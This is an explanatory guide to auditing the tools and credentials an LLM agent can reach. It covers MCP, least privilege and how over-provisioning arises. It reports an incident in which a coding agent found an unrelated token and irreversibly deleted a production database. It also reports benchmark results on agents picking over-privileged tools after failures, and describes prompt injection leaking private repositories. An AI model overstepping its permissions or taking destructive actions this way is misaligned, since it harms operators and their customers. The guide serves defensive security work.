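# Auditing the tools an LLM agent can reach: read, write and irreversible actions, credentials, and damage per call

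## What is an agent's tool surface, and what does an audit of it record?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions that other software carries out. A language model on its own only produces text. It can draft a message about a refund, but it cannot send the message or move the money. To do those things it needs tools, which are functions it can ask the surrounding software to run, such as a database query, a calendar entry or a payment. Most tools act on an outside system, and they usually need a credential, a secret or token that proves to that system who is acting. An audit lists every tool the agent can reach, marks what each one can change, records whose credential it uses, and estimates the most damage a single use can do.

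### How a tool call works

Take an invented example, a customer-support agent for an online shop that has a tool named `issue_refund`. The host, which is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, starts by giving the model a definition of the tool. The definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that sets out the arguments and their types:

```json
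{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer's payment",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "charge_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_usd": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["charge_id", "amount_usd"]
  }
}
```

The model receives this text together with the operator's standing instructions (the prompt) and the customer's message. If a refund fits the conversation, the model outputs a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. No money has moved yet. The host reads the request and either forwards it, blocks it, or holds it for a person to approve. If the host forwards it, a separate program runs the function and the payment provider pays out. The host returns the result to the model as more text, and the model continues, perhaps with another request. A call is one use of one tool with particular arguments.

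Many agents connect hosts to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that dates from November 2024. A program that offers tools in this way is an MCP server. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page for the version of 28 July 2026, defines the two requests that matter most to an auditor. With `tools/list` the host asks a server for its tools, and the server replies with definitions like the one above. A definition may also carry annotations, which are labels in which the tool's author describes its behaviour. With `tools/call` the host runs one tool:

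```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "charge_id": "ch_481", "amount_usd": 40 }
  }
}
```

(A real request also carries some metadata, such as the protocol version, which the example leaves out.)

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server may respond to `tools/list` with only the tools that the caller's credential permits, and that list may change over time. An auditor who sends the request with an administrator's token can therefore get a different list from the agent's, and last month's list may be out of date.

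The call above names a charge and an amount but contains no key or account, because the credential is stored elsewhere. For a server on the operator's own machine, it is commonly in the server's settings. *MCP's Identity Crisis*, a developer's blog post (peteski22, 2025), collects the official set-ups for GitHub, Grafana and Stripe, in which the operator gives the server a personal access token, a service account token and a secret API key respectively. For a server across the network, the host attaches an access token to the header of every HTTP request, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization specification requires. In both arrangements the model may never see the secret. This is good practice, but the tool definition and the conversation log can both look harmless to an auditor while the server holds a token that gives access to the whole account.

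### Tool surface and effective authority

An agent's tool surface is everything it can cause to happen through its tools, directly or indirectly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines this precisely as effective authority, the set of operation-and-resource pairs that the agent can bring about at a given moment, either directly or through any credential or server it can reach. For example, reading repository A, deleting repository A and reading repository B are three different pairs.

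Their running example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. The user logs in with a classic personal access token that has the `repo` scope (a scope is the set of operations and resources that a credential permits). With that token, the agent can call about 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, on any repository the user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues would require only two of those tools, both read-only, and no access to any other repository.

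Suppose the user can access 30 repositories and every tool acts on a repository. The agent can then reach roughly 40 × 30 = 1,200 tool-and-repository pairs, but its job needs only two. Removing the 38 unneeded tools still leaves 60 pairs, and restricting the token to one repository while keeping all the tools leaves 40. An operator has to do both to get down to two, so an audit that only lists the tools misses much of the excess access.

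Indirect access is harder to count. Saltzer and Schroeder described the problem in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, using the example of finding out whether a user named O'Hara can get at a certain file. One must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, an agent with no access to the payroll folder, but with a tool that adds accounts to groups, can add its own account to the group that reads payroll.

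A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can access. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of a tool that searches email. It can be used to steal data if the agent also has a tool that sends data outside the company and the inbox contains messages from strangers.

### Why the audit looks past the prompt

Operators often write limits into the prompt, such as "never refund more than $50". The audit does not count these as limits on the tool surface, because a prompt only changes which calls the model is likely to output. The payment provider never receives the prompt. It checks the credential and the arguments, and pays if both are valid. A $4,800 refund is therefore part of the support agent's tool surface unless software between the model and the payment provider refuses it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person be able to deny calls,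 but a host can comply with the protocol without allowing this.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's own choice of tools is a poor safeguard against excess access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 LLM agents across 544 scenarios, in which six picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less powerful one would have done the job.

An audit of this kind gives the maximum possible loss but not its probability. A well-instructed model will rarely attempt an absurd refund, and much surplus access goes unused. But an operator can establish the maximum loss by reading a token's scope and a server's code, whereas the chance of a bad call changes with the model version, the text the agent reads, and whether anybody is attacking it. Instructions in the prompt are still worth having because they prevent ordinary mistakes, though they don't lower the maximum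 loss.

Auditors usually judge whether the ceiling is too high by Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also leaves fewer programs to inspect when somebody suspects misuse. They didn't treat the principle as an absolute rule, but they thought a design that breaks it deserves a careful look.

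Unlike a payroll program, which has one job, a general assistant may get a new job every few minutes. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a fixed set of permissions large enough for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what any one task requires. For such an agent, least privilege may require different credentials at different times, and a single audit can only report on those in force when it was done.

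Access an agent doesn't need can cause harm in three ways: model error, prompt injection and stolen credentials. Model error can cause harm without an attacker. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, cites deployed agents that deleted production databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

Prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in content the agent reads and that the model follows as an instruction. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could read only that public repository would have prevented the leak, even if the model was fully deceived.

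Someone who steals an agent's credential can call the service directly and do everything the credential permits, including operations for which the agent never had a tool. Removing tools from the agent doesn't limit what the thief can do, so the audit has to record the credential's scope separately from the tool.

### How many tools can change things

Stein's study gives the best available picture of what agents' tools do. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, which Stein collected from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, for the period from November 2024 to February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Human validators agreed with the model's classification in 81%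 of cases.

Action tools make up 36% of the published tools, but their share of usage rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a whole computer. The effects of these tools depend almost entirely on the arguments of each call. Among servers from registered companies, the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%.

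"Usage" here is an estimate from downloads, not a count of observed calls. Stein could match download counts from two public package registries to only 3,854 of the servers, and counted one installation as one use of every tool on the server, which gives extra weight to servers with many tools. The estimate also leaves out most remotely hosted servers and all private, in-house tools, and Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. On one of the registries, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying a few popular servers could change the totals. The direction of the trend is more reliable than the 65% figure.

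Counting every tool on a server at each installation is a crude way to measure use, but that matters less for an audit. An agent connected to a new server can reach all of that server's tools, whether or not it ever calls them, so the count is a fairly good measure of access.

Stein's classes don't match the marks used in an audit. The study's action class doesn't separate changes the operator can easily undo from final ones, and Stein names reversibility as a distinction for later work. Some perception tools also do more than read. A web search, for example, discloses the search terms to an outside company.

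### The audit record

The audit record is a table with one row per tool and nine columns. The version below shows those columns as rows so that each can have an explanation, and it is filled in only for the invented shop's refund tool.

| Column | What it records | Entry for the refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The function and the server that offers it | `issue_refund`, payments server |
| Owner | The person who answers for the tool and can change or remove it | Head of payments |
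| Purpose | The task for which the agent needs it | Refund faulty or undelivered orders |
| Mark | Read, write or irreversible | Irreversible: the shop cannot pull back a refund once paid |
| Principal | The person, service or agent identity in whose name the call goes out | Service account `support-agent` |
| Scope | The operations and resources that the credential permits | Read charges and create refunds, for every charge in the account |
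| Maximum damage per call | The largest loss that any one permitted call can cause | $4,800, the largest charge still open to refund |
| Limits in force | Controls outside the model that refuse or hold a call | The provider rejects refunds above the original charge |
| Decision | Keep, narrow, put behind approval, or remove | Keep, but change the server to refuse refunds above $200 |

The mark shows whether the tool changes anything and whether the operator can undo the change in time. The damage column records the worst permitted call, so the row omits the support agent's usual refund, which might be $40. The limits omit the $50 rule from the prompt for the reason given earlier. The $200 cap is only a decision so far, so the damage figure stays at $4,800 until somebody has changed the server and checked that it refuses a larger refund.

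Principal and scope get separate columns because the principal is who a call is attributed to, while the scope is what the credential permits. Saltzer and Schroeder defined the principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. If the support agent ran on an employee's personal key, every refund would appear under that employee's name in the provider's log, even if the key permitted the same operations. A tool that can run under two credentials needs two rows. For example, a database query tool can only read data with a read-only login, but it can also change or delete data with an administrator's login.

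An auditor learns most by comparing a tool's purpose with the scope of its credential. The shop wants to refund faulty or undelivered orders, but its key allows refunds on every charge in the account. The $200 cap would not change what the key allows, because the server enforces the cap and a thief with the key could bypass the server. This difference between what the task needs and what the credential permits is called over-provisioning.

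## How do agents come to hold more access than they need?

Agents usually accumulate excess access during development, in small steps that each solve a real problem. If a grant of access is too narrow, the agent hits an error within minutes and won't work until the developer widens the grant. The developer has little reason to notice a grant that is too wide, because it causes no error.

### A prototype over eight weeks

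Suppose the invented shop with the refund agent wants a second agent to post a list of paid but unshipped orders in the warehouse team's chat channel each morning. This agent needs permission to read one table of orders and to post in one channel.

In the first week, the developer needs a login for the order database. The database administrator would take several days to create a new service account, so the developer pastes her own token into the settings of the server that runs the query. The first list of late orders appears that afternoon. Because she also maintains the database, her token can change or delete any table in it, even though the agent's only tool runs one fixed query. The database log attributes the agent's queries to her.

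Suppose a developer is setting up an agent, and the chat service rejects its first message with a "permission denied" error that doesn't name the missing scope. She adds one scope and gets the same error. She adds another, then selects every scope available, and the message goes through. The agent needed only one of those scopes, but now that the error is gone, she has no reason to find out which. The agent's chat token can now read private channels and message anyone in the company.

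Warehouse staff then ask whether the late parcels are late or already on the road. To answer, the agent needs only a tool that looks up a tracking number. The courier company's MCP server offers 18 tools, and connecting it gives the agent all of them, including tools that cancel a shipment or send it to a new address. The GitHub assistant likewise needed only two of its roughly 40 tools. The developer could filter the list, but that takes work and doesn't change how the demonstration looks.

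By the fourth week the list is good enough that staff ask why the agent can't fix the simple cases, such as an order stuck on a mistyped postcode. *Least privilege for AI agents* (Microsoft, July 2026) describes this as a common pattern. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job looks read-only. The job then grows to include fixing what the agent finds, which requires write access, and the team grants broader access than it intended without rethinking the role. The pattern is easy to recognize, though Microsoft doesn't say how many teams follow it and sells software for managing such roles.

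In the shop, rethinking the role would mean adding a tool that corrects the address on unshipped orders, with a login that can change only that field. The developer adds a general order-editing tool instead. Nobody has to approve it, because the agent has used her own token since the first week, and that token already permits every edit. Using her token removed the only point at which an administrator might have questioned the access.

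In week five, some orders are missing from the list. To find out why, she adds `run_sql`, a tool that runs any database query the model writes. The cause is a time-zone error, which she fixes in ten minutes, but she leaves `run_sql` in place in case it helps again. The tool uses her token, so it can delete the orders table. Nobody wanted it as a feature, yet it expands the agent's tool surface more than any other addition.

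When a colleague objects to the agent's access in week six, the developer adds a sentence to the prompt: "Use run_sql only to read." The model will probably comply most of the time, but the database will still accept a deletion. Microsoft lists this as a common pitfall. A team that relies on how it expects the agent to behave, without enforcing a hard limit, leaves the agent open to prompt injection and to gradual drift in its job.

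In week seven the shop changes couriers. The developer connects the new courier's server and keeps the old one for returns. In week eight the agent goes live with its existing settings, because nobody remembers which scope serves which feature and removing one could break something. Microsoft describes two ways that excess access stays in place. A team may grant an Owner or Admin role to unblock a pilot and never revisit it once the pilot works, or somebody may grant temporary access with no expiry date, and it becomes permanent.

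Microsoft warns that connections that each seem harmless can together allow actions that nobody authorized. The late-orders agent can read customers' notes, edit orders and redirect parcels. An instruction injected into one customer's note could therefore make the agent send somebody else's parcel to a new address.

Each of these steps leaves a trace that an auditor can look for in the audit record:

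| How the access arrived | Typical trace in the record |
|---|---|
| The developer pasted in her own token | The principal is a named employee, not a service account |
| She chose the widest scope to clear an error | The scope includes operations that no tool's purpose calls for |
| She connected a whole server for one tool | Several rows have no purpose |
| The agent began to fix what it found | The purpose is still "report late orders", but the mark is write or irreversible |
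| A debugging tool stayed in | The purpose is a problem that somebody has already solved |
| A sentence in the prompt replaced a permission | The limits column is empty, although colleagues believe there is a limit |
| Nobody removed old scopes | The owner can't name a current task for the row |

### How common is excess access?

Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of excess access in general, which Koishybayev and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022. It found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. A GitHub workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test newly submitted code. A share so close to 100% suggests a common cause, such as a permissive default setting, more than it suggests separate misjudgements.

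The second figure is that identities, meaning the accounts of people and programs, used only 1% of the permissions they held across several cloud providers. Parkinson and colleagues attribute it to one vendor's analysis and cite a March 2023 Microsoft blog post by Joy Chik, which reports findings from the *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*. The post also announced new features in Microsoft's identity products, so the company had a commercial interest in the finding. Some unused permissions are also necessary. For example, an administrator may go years without restoring a backup but still need permission to do it.

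The 99.8% and 1% figures describe scripts and ordinary cloud accounts from before MCP existed, so they shouldn't be quoted as facts about LLM agents. They are still relevant because the same people grant agents their access, often through the same settings pages and under the same deadlines. It would be surprising if agents had much less unneeded access.

The same excess access may be riskier with an agent than with a scripted workflow. Parkinson and colleagues observe that excess access persists because its holders never use most of it. A workflow runs the same script every day, so a permission the script doesn't use stays idle until somebody edits the script or breaks in. An agent chooses its actions afresh on each run, so it may use an idle permission the first time something goes wrong.

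### The PocketOS deletion

That happened to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it on X the next day in his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and set out to get past the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's data. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

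Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. But it gave access to Railway's entire API, the interface other programs use to send Railway instructions. The agent sent one request containing the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. The API accepted the token and deleted the production volume without requiring confirmation. Crane said this took nine seconds.

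A list of the agent's tools would not have included `volumeDelete`. The agent could read files and run commands, as coding agents ordinarily can, but one of the files it could read contained a token that gave it further access. From the day Crane saved that file, the agent's effective authority included deleting the production database.

#### What the token could have been

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that every token effectively gave administrator access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its engineer Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token. One covers everything in an account, one covers a single workspace, and one covers a single project and can be narrowed to one environment. A separate login flow lets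 outside applications ask a user for specific permissions. PocketOS's token was account-wide. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

Abdelwahab's account contradicts Crane's on environments and projects, but Crane seems to have a point about operations. None of the three kinds of token, as Abdelwahab describes them, is limited to managing domains. If Crane needed the token for the live service's domains, a token limited to that project might still have been able to delete the project's volumes. A narrower token would have let the agent destroy fewer things, but perhaps would not have protected the one that mattered most.

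#### The rules in the prompt

PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane later asked it to explain the deletion, it produced a text that listed the rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The text was widely quoted as a confession. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, advised caution because some of the details come from the chatbot. A model asked afterwards for its reasons will generate plausible ones, which are weak evidence of what led to the call.

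The rules the agent cited are better evidence than its explanation, because Crane confirms that they were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and those of his own project. One rule prohibited destructive git commands (git is the program that tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the data through a web request to a hosting company, which violated the rule's evident purpose but not its wording. Rules in a prompt tend to have such gaps because people write them for the accidents they can imagine. Restricting the token's permissions avoids this problem, because a token that can't delete volumes will fail to do so however the agent phrases the request.

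#### What happened to the backups

Accounts of the recovery changed over several days, and some outdated versions still circulate. Crane wrote in his first post that the volume-level backups were deleted along with the database because Railway stored them on the same volume. He quoted Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. PocketOS restored the old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while customers arrived to collect cars.

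On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from the moment they were in touch. Crane had tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and had quoted a reply from him, but the 30 minutes came at the end of roughly two days without the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

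Abdelwahab says that customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. He adds that the agent's request set off a chain of deletions that made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway has since delayed the deletion of the backups too. That fix suggests that the request had started to delete the backups, or at least the records that pointed to them. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says which copy the restored data came from.

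Crane could not have relied on the offsite copies when he connected the agent. As far as he knew, the backups were on the volume they were supposed to protect, and for the first 30 hours Railway couldn't promise him anything better. An auditor assessing `volumeDelete` in March 2026 would have been right to treat the loss as permanent, even though Railway recovered the data in April.

#### Railway's 48-hour delay

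Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API request that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. A reply written on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* also describes this difference. Programs, including agents, mostly use the API rather than the dashboard. After the incident, Railway applied the same 48-hour window to the API, an arrangement known as a soft delete.

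The 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes. But a company that closes at weekends could lose a volume on Friday afternoon and not discover it until Monday morning, after the delay has run out. The delay also applies only to deleting a volume, not to deleting data inside the database, which doesn't go through Railway's API. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer writing as docrocket-mad had to ask Railway's engineers to look for a disaster backup after a single database command removed a whole group of tables.

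The delay also doesn't limit what any token can do. Abdelwahab promises to review how customers create tokens, and he recommends that agents connect through Railway's own MCP server, where logins are short-lived, the user picks which projects to share, and the set of tools is fixed. His conclusion that an agent therefore can't go rogue goes too far, because the PocketOS agent deleted a Railway volume without needing a Railway tool. An agent connected to the official server could do the same if an old token were still on the disk.

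### Other incidents, and a count of 188

A faulty restriction can also let an agent do something its operator had ruled out. Crane's post recounts an earlier Cursor case, from December 2025, involving Plan Mode, a setting that restricts the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. By Crane's account, an agent in that period deleted files and shut down running programs although its user had typed an instruction to run nothing, and a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. The operator had chosen a restriction in software, not just in the prompt, and it failed. Crane was building a case against Cursor, so the details deserve some caution. Whatever the details, a control belongs in the audit record's limits column only after somebody has tried a forbidden call and seen it fail.

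Cases like these are easy to collect, but it is hard to estimate a rate from them. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for monitoring AI agents, so the count is best treated as a vendor's figure. The description of the cases doesn't specify where Cyera searched, what it accepted as damage, whether it confirmed each report, or whether it merged several reports of one event, all of which affect the total. The figure supports the claim that agents do damage without attackers, which PocketOS already establishes. However, operators can't use it to estimate how likely such damage is without knowing how many agents were in use, since 188 incidents would be alarming among a thousand agents but would mean very little among ten million.

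### Do agents use the surplus?

A controlled test can get closer to a rate, but it is less realistic. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, which measures how often an agent picks a more powerful tool than its task requires. This is the test of 11 agents and 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite.

Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools that can all do it, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. In one example, the user asks a question about a calendar. The agent can answer it with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that opens the user's whole workspace, including emails and files. Because the low-privilege tools are sufficient, an agent in these scenarios never needs to pick a higher-privilege one.

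The researchers invented the tools, modelling them on patterns in a large collection of real ones. They kept a tool only if two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, both judged that it could complete its task. Two human annotators then reviewed every scenario, and a third person helped resolve disagreements. The researchers also rejected descriptions that made the narrow tools sound weak.

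The agent has up to five turns. When it uses a low-privilege tool, the simulation may return a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. The agent can then retry the tool, try another low-privilege one, or switch to a high-privilege one. Let *U* be the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out, and let *p*(*t*) be the privilege level of tool *t*. Choosing tool *h* counts as over-privileged if *U* contains some tool *l* with *p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*). The agent can therefore use a high-privilege tool without penalty only after it has tried all three low-privilege ones.

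Among the six models that made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios, two small open ones had the highest rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The rates also varied with the kind of excess on offer, as these four models show:

| Kind of excess | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
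| Using administrator rights where a user's would do | 72.7% | 42.4% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Skipping a validation or approval step | 74.1% | 45.7% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Retrieving more data than the task needs | 49.5% | 31.3% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| Making a lasting change where a temporary one would do | 44.0% | 27.5% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Affecting many users or systems instead of one | 28.3% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

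Most models did worst on the first two rows, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a preference for actions that remove an obstacle directly. But the two most careful models in the table most often erred by making permanent changes where temporary ones would have been enough, which is a concern for an audit of irreversible actions.

#### What a failed call does

The most useful result for an operator is that 48 of the 53 times GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool, it did so after a temporary fault in a narrow one. It picked a broad tool first in only 5 of the 544 scenarios (about 0.9%), but did so 13 times after trying one narrow tool and 35 times after trying two. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and the Qwen models.

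A developer who tests an agent while every service is responding would see almost none of this, and GPT-5.2 would look nearly perfect. Agents turn to the broad tools when a connection drops or a service is overloaded, which may well happen when nobody is watching. The PocketOS agent also turned to a broader credential after running into an obstacle, although a single incident can't confirm the pattern.

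Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was a security principle in the prompt, which told agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before moving up. This reduced over-privileged use on the three Qwen models they tested, but the effect weakened once narrow tools had begun to fail, when operators would most want it. The second was existing safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing a harmful request and choosing a less powerful tool for a harmless one appear to be separate skills. The third remedy, training aimed directly at tool choice, worked better. It reduced over-privileged choices on Qwen3-8B to 27.0%, which is still too high for an operator to rely on the agent's restraint.

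#### What this means for a surplus tool

ToolPrivBench is a simulation in which no tool did anything real, and its percentages don't transfer to a working agent. Half of the tools in every scenario were over-privileged, so an agent choosing at random would start with one 50% of the time, whereas a real agent might have one such tool among thirty. The scenarios are also short, and the tools in each do nearly the same job. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets of tools, partly overlapping tools and longer tasks could give different results. Some of the behaviour they count as a fault is also debatable. An agent breaks the benchmark's rule if it sees two narrow tools fail and moves to a broad one before trying the third, but a person under time pressure might do the same.

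The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The narrow tools were sufficient in every scenario, so an operator could have removed the three broad ones, which would have reduced the rate of over-privileged use to zero for all eleven models. No prompt or training in the study brought the rate close to zero.

Sometimes a real task needs more than the narrow tool can do. The agent then fails, somebody notices, and the developer makes a deliberate decision about whether to grant more access. This is a nuisance, but it brings a person into the kind of decision that the late-orders agent's developer had nobody to ask about. Leaving `run_sql` in place as a fallback lets the agent make that decision by itself, most likely when the usual query has timed out.

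## How do you find every tool an agent can reach?

An auditor can start with the list of tools that the host gives the model, but that list may not show everything the agent can reach. The token in the PocketOS deletion, for example, was in an ordinary file and wasn't on any tool list. The auditor therefore has to check what each tool can open, start or log in to, and then repeat the check for everything found.

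### The procedure

1. Write down every tool that the host declares to the model. A recorded request from the host to the model is the best source, because it contains exactly what the model received.
2. Add the host's built-in tools, such as a file editor or a shell (a tool that runs any command the model types). Settings files often omit these because nobody had to configure them.
3. Send `tools/list` to every connected MCP server with the agent's own credential, and add everything that comes back. Send `resources/list` as well, since a server can also offer data for reading that doesn't appear among its tools.
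4. For each item that runs code, browses, sends requests or reads files, add what it can reach: command-line programs, network addresses, credentials in readable files, and other agents.
5. Repeat step 4 for everything new, trying the new items together with the old ones. Stop when a whole pass adds nothing.

Suppose the shop's developer runs a coding agent called Pi on her laptop. Composio's *How to integrate GitHub MCP with Pi* describes Pi as a minimal agent with four built-in tools: read, write, edit and bash, which is a shell. On this invented laptop, the search might go as follows:

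| Pass | What it adds | How the agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `read`, `write`, `edit`, `bash` | The host declares them |
| 1 | Every program and file the developer can use, and every address the laptop can contact | `bash` runs under her account |
| 2 | The order database, with permission to change any table | A settings file contains her database token |
| 2 | Her account with the shop's cloud provider | She has left the provider's command-line program logged in |
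| 3 | A nightly job that runs under a separate service account | Her cloud account can edit and start the job |
| 4 | Deletion of the shop's backups | The service account has permission to delete them |
| 5 | Nothing | |

The developer's own account can't delete the backups, but the agent can do it by editing a job that runs under an account with more permissions than hers. Saltzer and Schroeder's example of O'Hara's file shows the same kind of indirect access.

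In mathematical terms, the result is a closure. Let *S*₀ be the starting list, and let *R*(*S*) be everything the agent can open, start or log in to by using the items in *S*, alone or together. Each pass computes

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ *R*(*S*ₙ),

and the search ends when *S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ. Two agents that can call each other cause no endless loop, because the second visit adds nothing.

*R* applies to the whole set because some access needs two items at once. For example, an agent may need both a program that sends web requests and a token stored in a file to delete a database. An auditor who inspected the two items separately could pass both as harmless.

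### What the configuration file leaves out

An auditor who reads only the configuration file will usually miss some tools. GitHub's README for its MCP server (2026) gives the entry that connects the server to the VS Code editor. The entry contains only a label, a connection type and an address, although the connection gives the agent dozens of tools.

Finding the file can also take some work. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. A language model classified the code, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They found that 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, `mcp.json`. The other 14.8% keep it only in a database, which may be the storage inside a user's browser.

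The 85.2% includes 8.8% that use both a file and a database. These applications typically keep a project's servers in the file, and those that users add or the application discovers while running in the database. An auditor who read only the file would get a plausible list that lacked the least familiar servers. A few applications outside the study's categories write the servers into the program or take them from the command line. It is safer to search for typical contents, such as the setting `mcpServers`, than for a file name, and then to compare the results with the servers that are running.

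The sample consists of public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, so the percentages may not hold for companies' private agents. But MCP doesn't set a standard place for the list, so private developers can also put it anywhere.

A server that runs on the operator's machine has access of its own, separate from the tools it offers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar hosts by default run such servers without a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program can touch. A server with a single weather tool can therefore read the user's files and the API keys in the user's settings. The agent can't request those files through the weather tool as written, but a faulty or malicious version of the server could use them. The inventory should list the server's own access next to its tools.

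### How many tools does GitHub's server bring?

Errico and colleagues report over 90 tools on GitHub's official MCP server. Parkinson and colleagues report about 40 for a user with a classic token and the `repo` scope. Both figures can be right, because GitHub changed the server between the two reports and the list of tools depends on the token.

In July 2025, GitHub still turned on every toolset (a named group of tools) by default. That October, GitHub (2025) cut the default to five toolsets and merged six tools for reading pull requests (proposed code changes) into one. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) merged another 13 tools into four. Errico and colleagues' paper is from November, but it mentions a separate tool for deleting workflow logs, which isn't in any of the five default toolsets. Their figure probably describes the older setup with every toolset on.

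Since January 2026 the server has also hidden tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover, as GitHub (2026) announced. It can't detect the permissions of a fine-grained token, which a user can restrict to particular repositories and operations. For those tokens it shows every tool and leaves GitHub's API to refuse the forbidden calls. The README for version 1.4.0, from June 2026, gives the scopes each tool needs, and from these one can work out the length of the list for a server on the user's own machine:

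| Toolsets | Token | Tools listed |
|---|---|---|
| All | Fine-grained | 83 |
| All | Classic, `repo` scope only | 69 |
| Default | Fine-grained | 41 |
| Default | Classic, `repo` scope only | 39 |
| Default, in read-only mode | Fine-grained | 25 |

The count of 39 tools matches the "about 40" that Parkinson and colleagues reported, although they used a later version. Of the 41 default tools, 16 can write, and they also counted 16. Two tools are unavailable with the classic token because they look up teams in an organization, which needs another scope. GitHub's hosted version of the server offers four more tools than the local one.

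A longer tool list doesn't necessarily mean the agent has more access. A fine-grained token that can only read one repository produces the list of 41 tools, while the classic token, which grants far more access, produces a shorter one.

Merging tools also shortens the list without removing much of what an agent can do. In October 2025, GitHub merged 19 tools into five over two rounds, giving each new tool a `method` argument that selects the operation. The tool for reading pull requests, `pull_request_read`, had six methods that month and nine by June 2026. The tool for writing reviews, `pull_request_review_write`, started with three methods, and the June README mentions two more, for resolving and reopening a discussion. These additions created no new tool names, so an auditor who compared the October and June tool lists by name would have missed two new write operations.

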